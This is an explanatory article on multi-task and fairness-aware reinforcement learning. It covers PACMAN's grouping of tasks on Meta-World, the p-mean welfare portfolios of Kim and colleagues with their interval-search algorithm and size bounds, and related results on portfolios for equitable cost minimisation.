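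The second test used Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. PACMAN was trained on 30 tasks and tested on the other 20. The tasks have no obvious parameters, so Ge and colleagues fed a written description of each one to a language model and reduced the model's internal features to 50 numbers. After 12,000 updates on the new tasks, PACMAN succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 44% for MOORE, the best baseline, which PACMAN also used to train its own policies. None of the guarantees applies here, because the transitions differ between tasks and 50 parameters are far too many for greedy intersection.

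The way PACMAN forms groups also mattered. Without further training on new tasks, PACMAN's success rate on Meta-World was 48%, compared with 33% for the best standard clustering method and 25% for random groups. On the half-cheetah, k-means++ came much closer, with a return of −90 against PACMAN's −74. PACMAN had more tasks with very good results there, but also a few outliers that did worse, as expected of a method that aims to cover most tasks.

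### Why a fourth policy made results worse

In a separate Meta-World experiment, Ge and colleagues varied the number of policies:

| Policies | Success rate on new tasks |
|---|---|
| MOORE, a single policy | 43% |
| PACMAN, k = 1 | 31% |
| PACMAN, k = 2 | 50% |
| PACMAN, k = 3 | 62% |
| PACMAN, k = 4 | 35% |

As with PREC, extra policies can hurt when training data are scarce, because adding a group leaves each policy fewer tasks from which to learn general skills. Once three groups cover the training tasks, splitting them further mainly reduces the data available to each policy.

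That explanation is plausible, though the drop is surprisingly large for a change from three groups to four. The result for k = 1 is also odd, because a single group containing all the tasks should perform about as well as MOORE, but it did 12 percentage points worse. Some of these differences may come from the set-up or from chance.

The radius τ can matter just as much. With three policies, the success rate without further training was 60% for a radius of 0.6 but 25% for 0.5. Ge and colleagues call the method relatively robust to small changes in the radius. This is true from 0.6 to 0.8 but not below 0.6. A small radius probably leaves groups with too few tasks.

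### When the fairness rule is undecided

Welfare portfolios address a different problem, in which one policy must serve everybody but decision-makers disagree about what it should optimise. For example, some managers of a health service may want to maximise the average benefit, while others want to protect the worst-off. Kim and colleagues represent these views by different values of p in the p-mean, which rises from the minimum benefit to the average as p increases to 1.

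For an approximation factor α between 0 and 1, a set of policies is an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p up to 1, it contains a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the best attainable. The p-mean can be applied to expected returns or to the returns of each episode.

Of the car service's three policies, the moderate policy B, at (7, 7), is best for p below about 0.66, and the fast policy A, at (12, 3), is best above that. B falls furthest short at p = 1, where it scores 7 and A scores 7.5, so B alone is a 0.93-approximate portfolio. Adding A makes the portfolio exact.

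The algorithm finds such a portfolio without trying every p. It begins at

$$p_0=-\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

At $p_0$, the p-mean of any value vector is at most 1/α times its minimum, so the best policy for $p_0$ is within a factor of α of optimal for every lower p. With α = 0.9, $p_0$ is −6.6 for two users and −65.6 for 1,000.

The next step relies on the fact that the p-mean of a fixed set of values never falls as p rises. Let $W_p(\pi)$ be policy π's p-mean and $W_p^*$ the best attainable. If $W_a(\pi)\ge\alpha W_b^*$ for some a below b, then for every p between them

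$$W_p(\pi)\;\ge\;W_a(\pi)\;\ge\;\alpha W_b^*\;\ge\;\alpha W_p^*$$

A single comparison thus covers the whole interval. The algorithm repeatedly halves the remaining range until it finds an interval that the current policy can cover. It then trains a new policy for the upper end of that interval, and continues until it reaches p = 1. For the car service with α = 0.9, B's score of 7 is above 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so the search stops with B alone. With α = 0.95, the threshold is 7.125, so the search also adds A.

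### How large a portfolio has to be

Each time the algorithm moves to a new policy, except perhaps the last, the best attainable welfare has risen by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. If every reward lies between a positive minimum and κ times that minimum, welfare can rise by a factor of at most κ in total. The number of policies is therefore at most about

$$1+\frac{2\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

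With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, this is 88, and it does not grow with the number of users.

Many reward functions can be zero or negative, which violates the assumption. But the counting argument depends only on the ratio of the best attainable average to the best attainable minimum. For the car service, that ratio is 7.5/7, so two policies are enough for a 0.9-approximate portfolio. The ratio can be finite even if some rewards are zero, as long as one policy gives every user a positive reward.

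Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems: sharing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, choosing which mothers in India should receive calls from health workers, and running a taxi on four routes. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it solves only one welfare problem for each policy in the portfolio. It repeatedly picks the midpoint of the interval where the existing policies appear to do worst. The table shows the smallest fraction of the best known welfare that each portfolio reached over a grid of p values.

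| Problem | Policies | Full algorithm | Welfare problems solved | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 |

Two or three policies were enough to stay above 90% in every problem. Randomly chosen policies did far worse, reaching 0.545 with two policies for the health calls. However, all the tests selected from existing policies, such as 10,000 for disaster aid and 200 for the health calls, so solving a welfare problem meant searching a list. If each welfare problem required a new training run, finding seven policies would take 69 runs, which is a lot of computation.

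The guarantee also depends on solving each welfare problem exactly. In the taxi environment, a portfolio of eight policies built for α = 0.9 reached only 0.87, probably because the learning algorithm had not found the best policies.

### Uncertain fairness and different users

Portfolios stay small because p is a single number. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) applies the same idea to minimising costs. For n users and a one-parameter family of objectives that runs from the total cost to the largest cost, a portfolio within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost needs on the order of (log n)/ε solutions. For 1,000 users and ε = 0.1, the paper's construction uses about 74. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 population groups in Mississippi, for every objective in such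 a family, at least one of four plans for ten new pharmacies came within 15% of the lowest cost.

If any weighting of the users is allowed, the number of solutions needed can grow exponentially with the number of users. Gupta and colleagues build an example with one solution for each group of users. The solution for a group of g users has a cost of $3^g$ for each member and an enormous cost for everyone else. If the members of one group get equal weight and everyone else gets none, the solution for any larger group containing them costs at least three times as much as their own, and any solution that leaves out a member costs even more. A portfolio within a factor of two of the optimum therefore needs all $2^n-1$ solutions for n users, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred users.

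Some families lie between these extremes. In one, each objective sorts the costs from highest to lowest and applies weights that never increase down the list, so that the worst-off count most, whoever they are. For this family, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, prove that some problems need a portfolio of nearly polynomial size in n, even to come within a factor of order log n of the optimum. For sharing identical jobs among n machines of different speeds, however, on the order of log n solutions are enough to come within a constant factor slightly above four.

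A welfare portfolio can be small even when a few policies cannot satisfy a varied population. For the 100 users with incompatible wishes, choosing a behaviour uniformly at random gives everyone 0.01, and no single policy has a higher p-mean for any p up to 1, so that one policy is a perfect portfolio. But if users can have different policies, ten specialised policies give ten users a value of 1 each, and the total rises from 1 to 10.

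Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together, when k policies may run at once and nobody has settled how to weigh the users who fit none of them well. A designer could then apply the p-mean to the value each user gets from their best policy in the set. This p-mean still never falls as p rises, so the same interval search would produce a short list of sets of k policies. The main difficulty would be finding the best set for each p, which is NP-hard even for the plain sum when the policies come from a fixed list.
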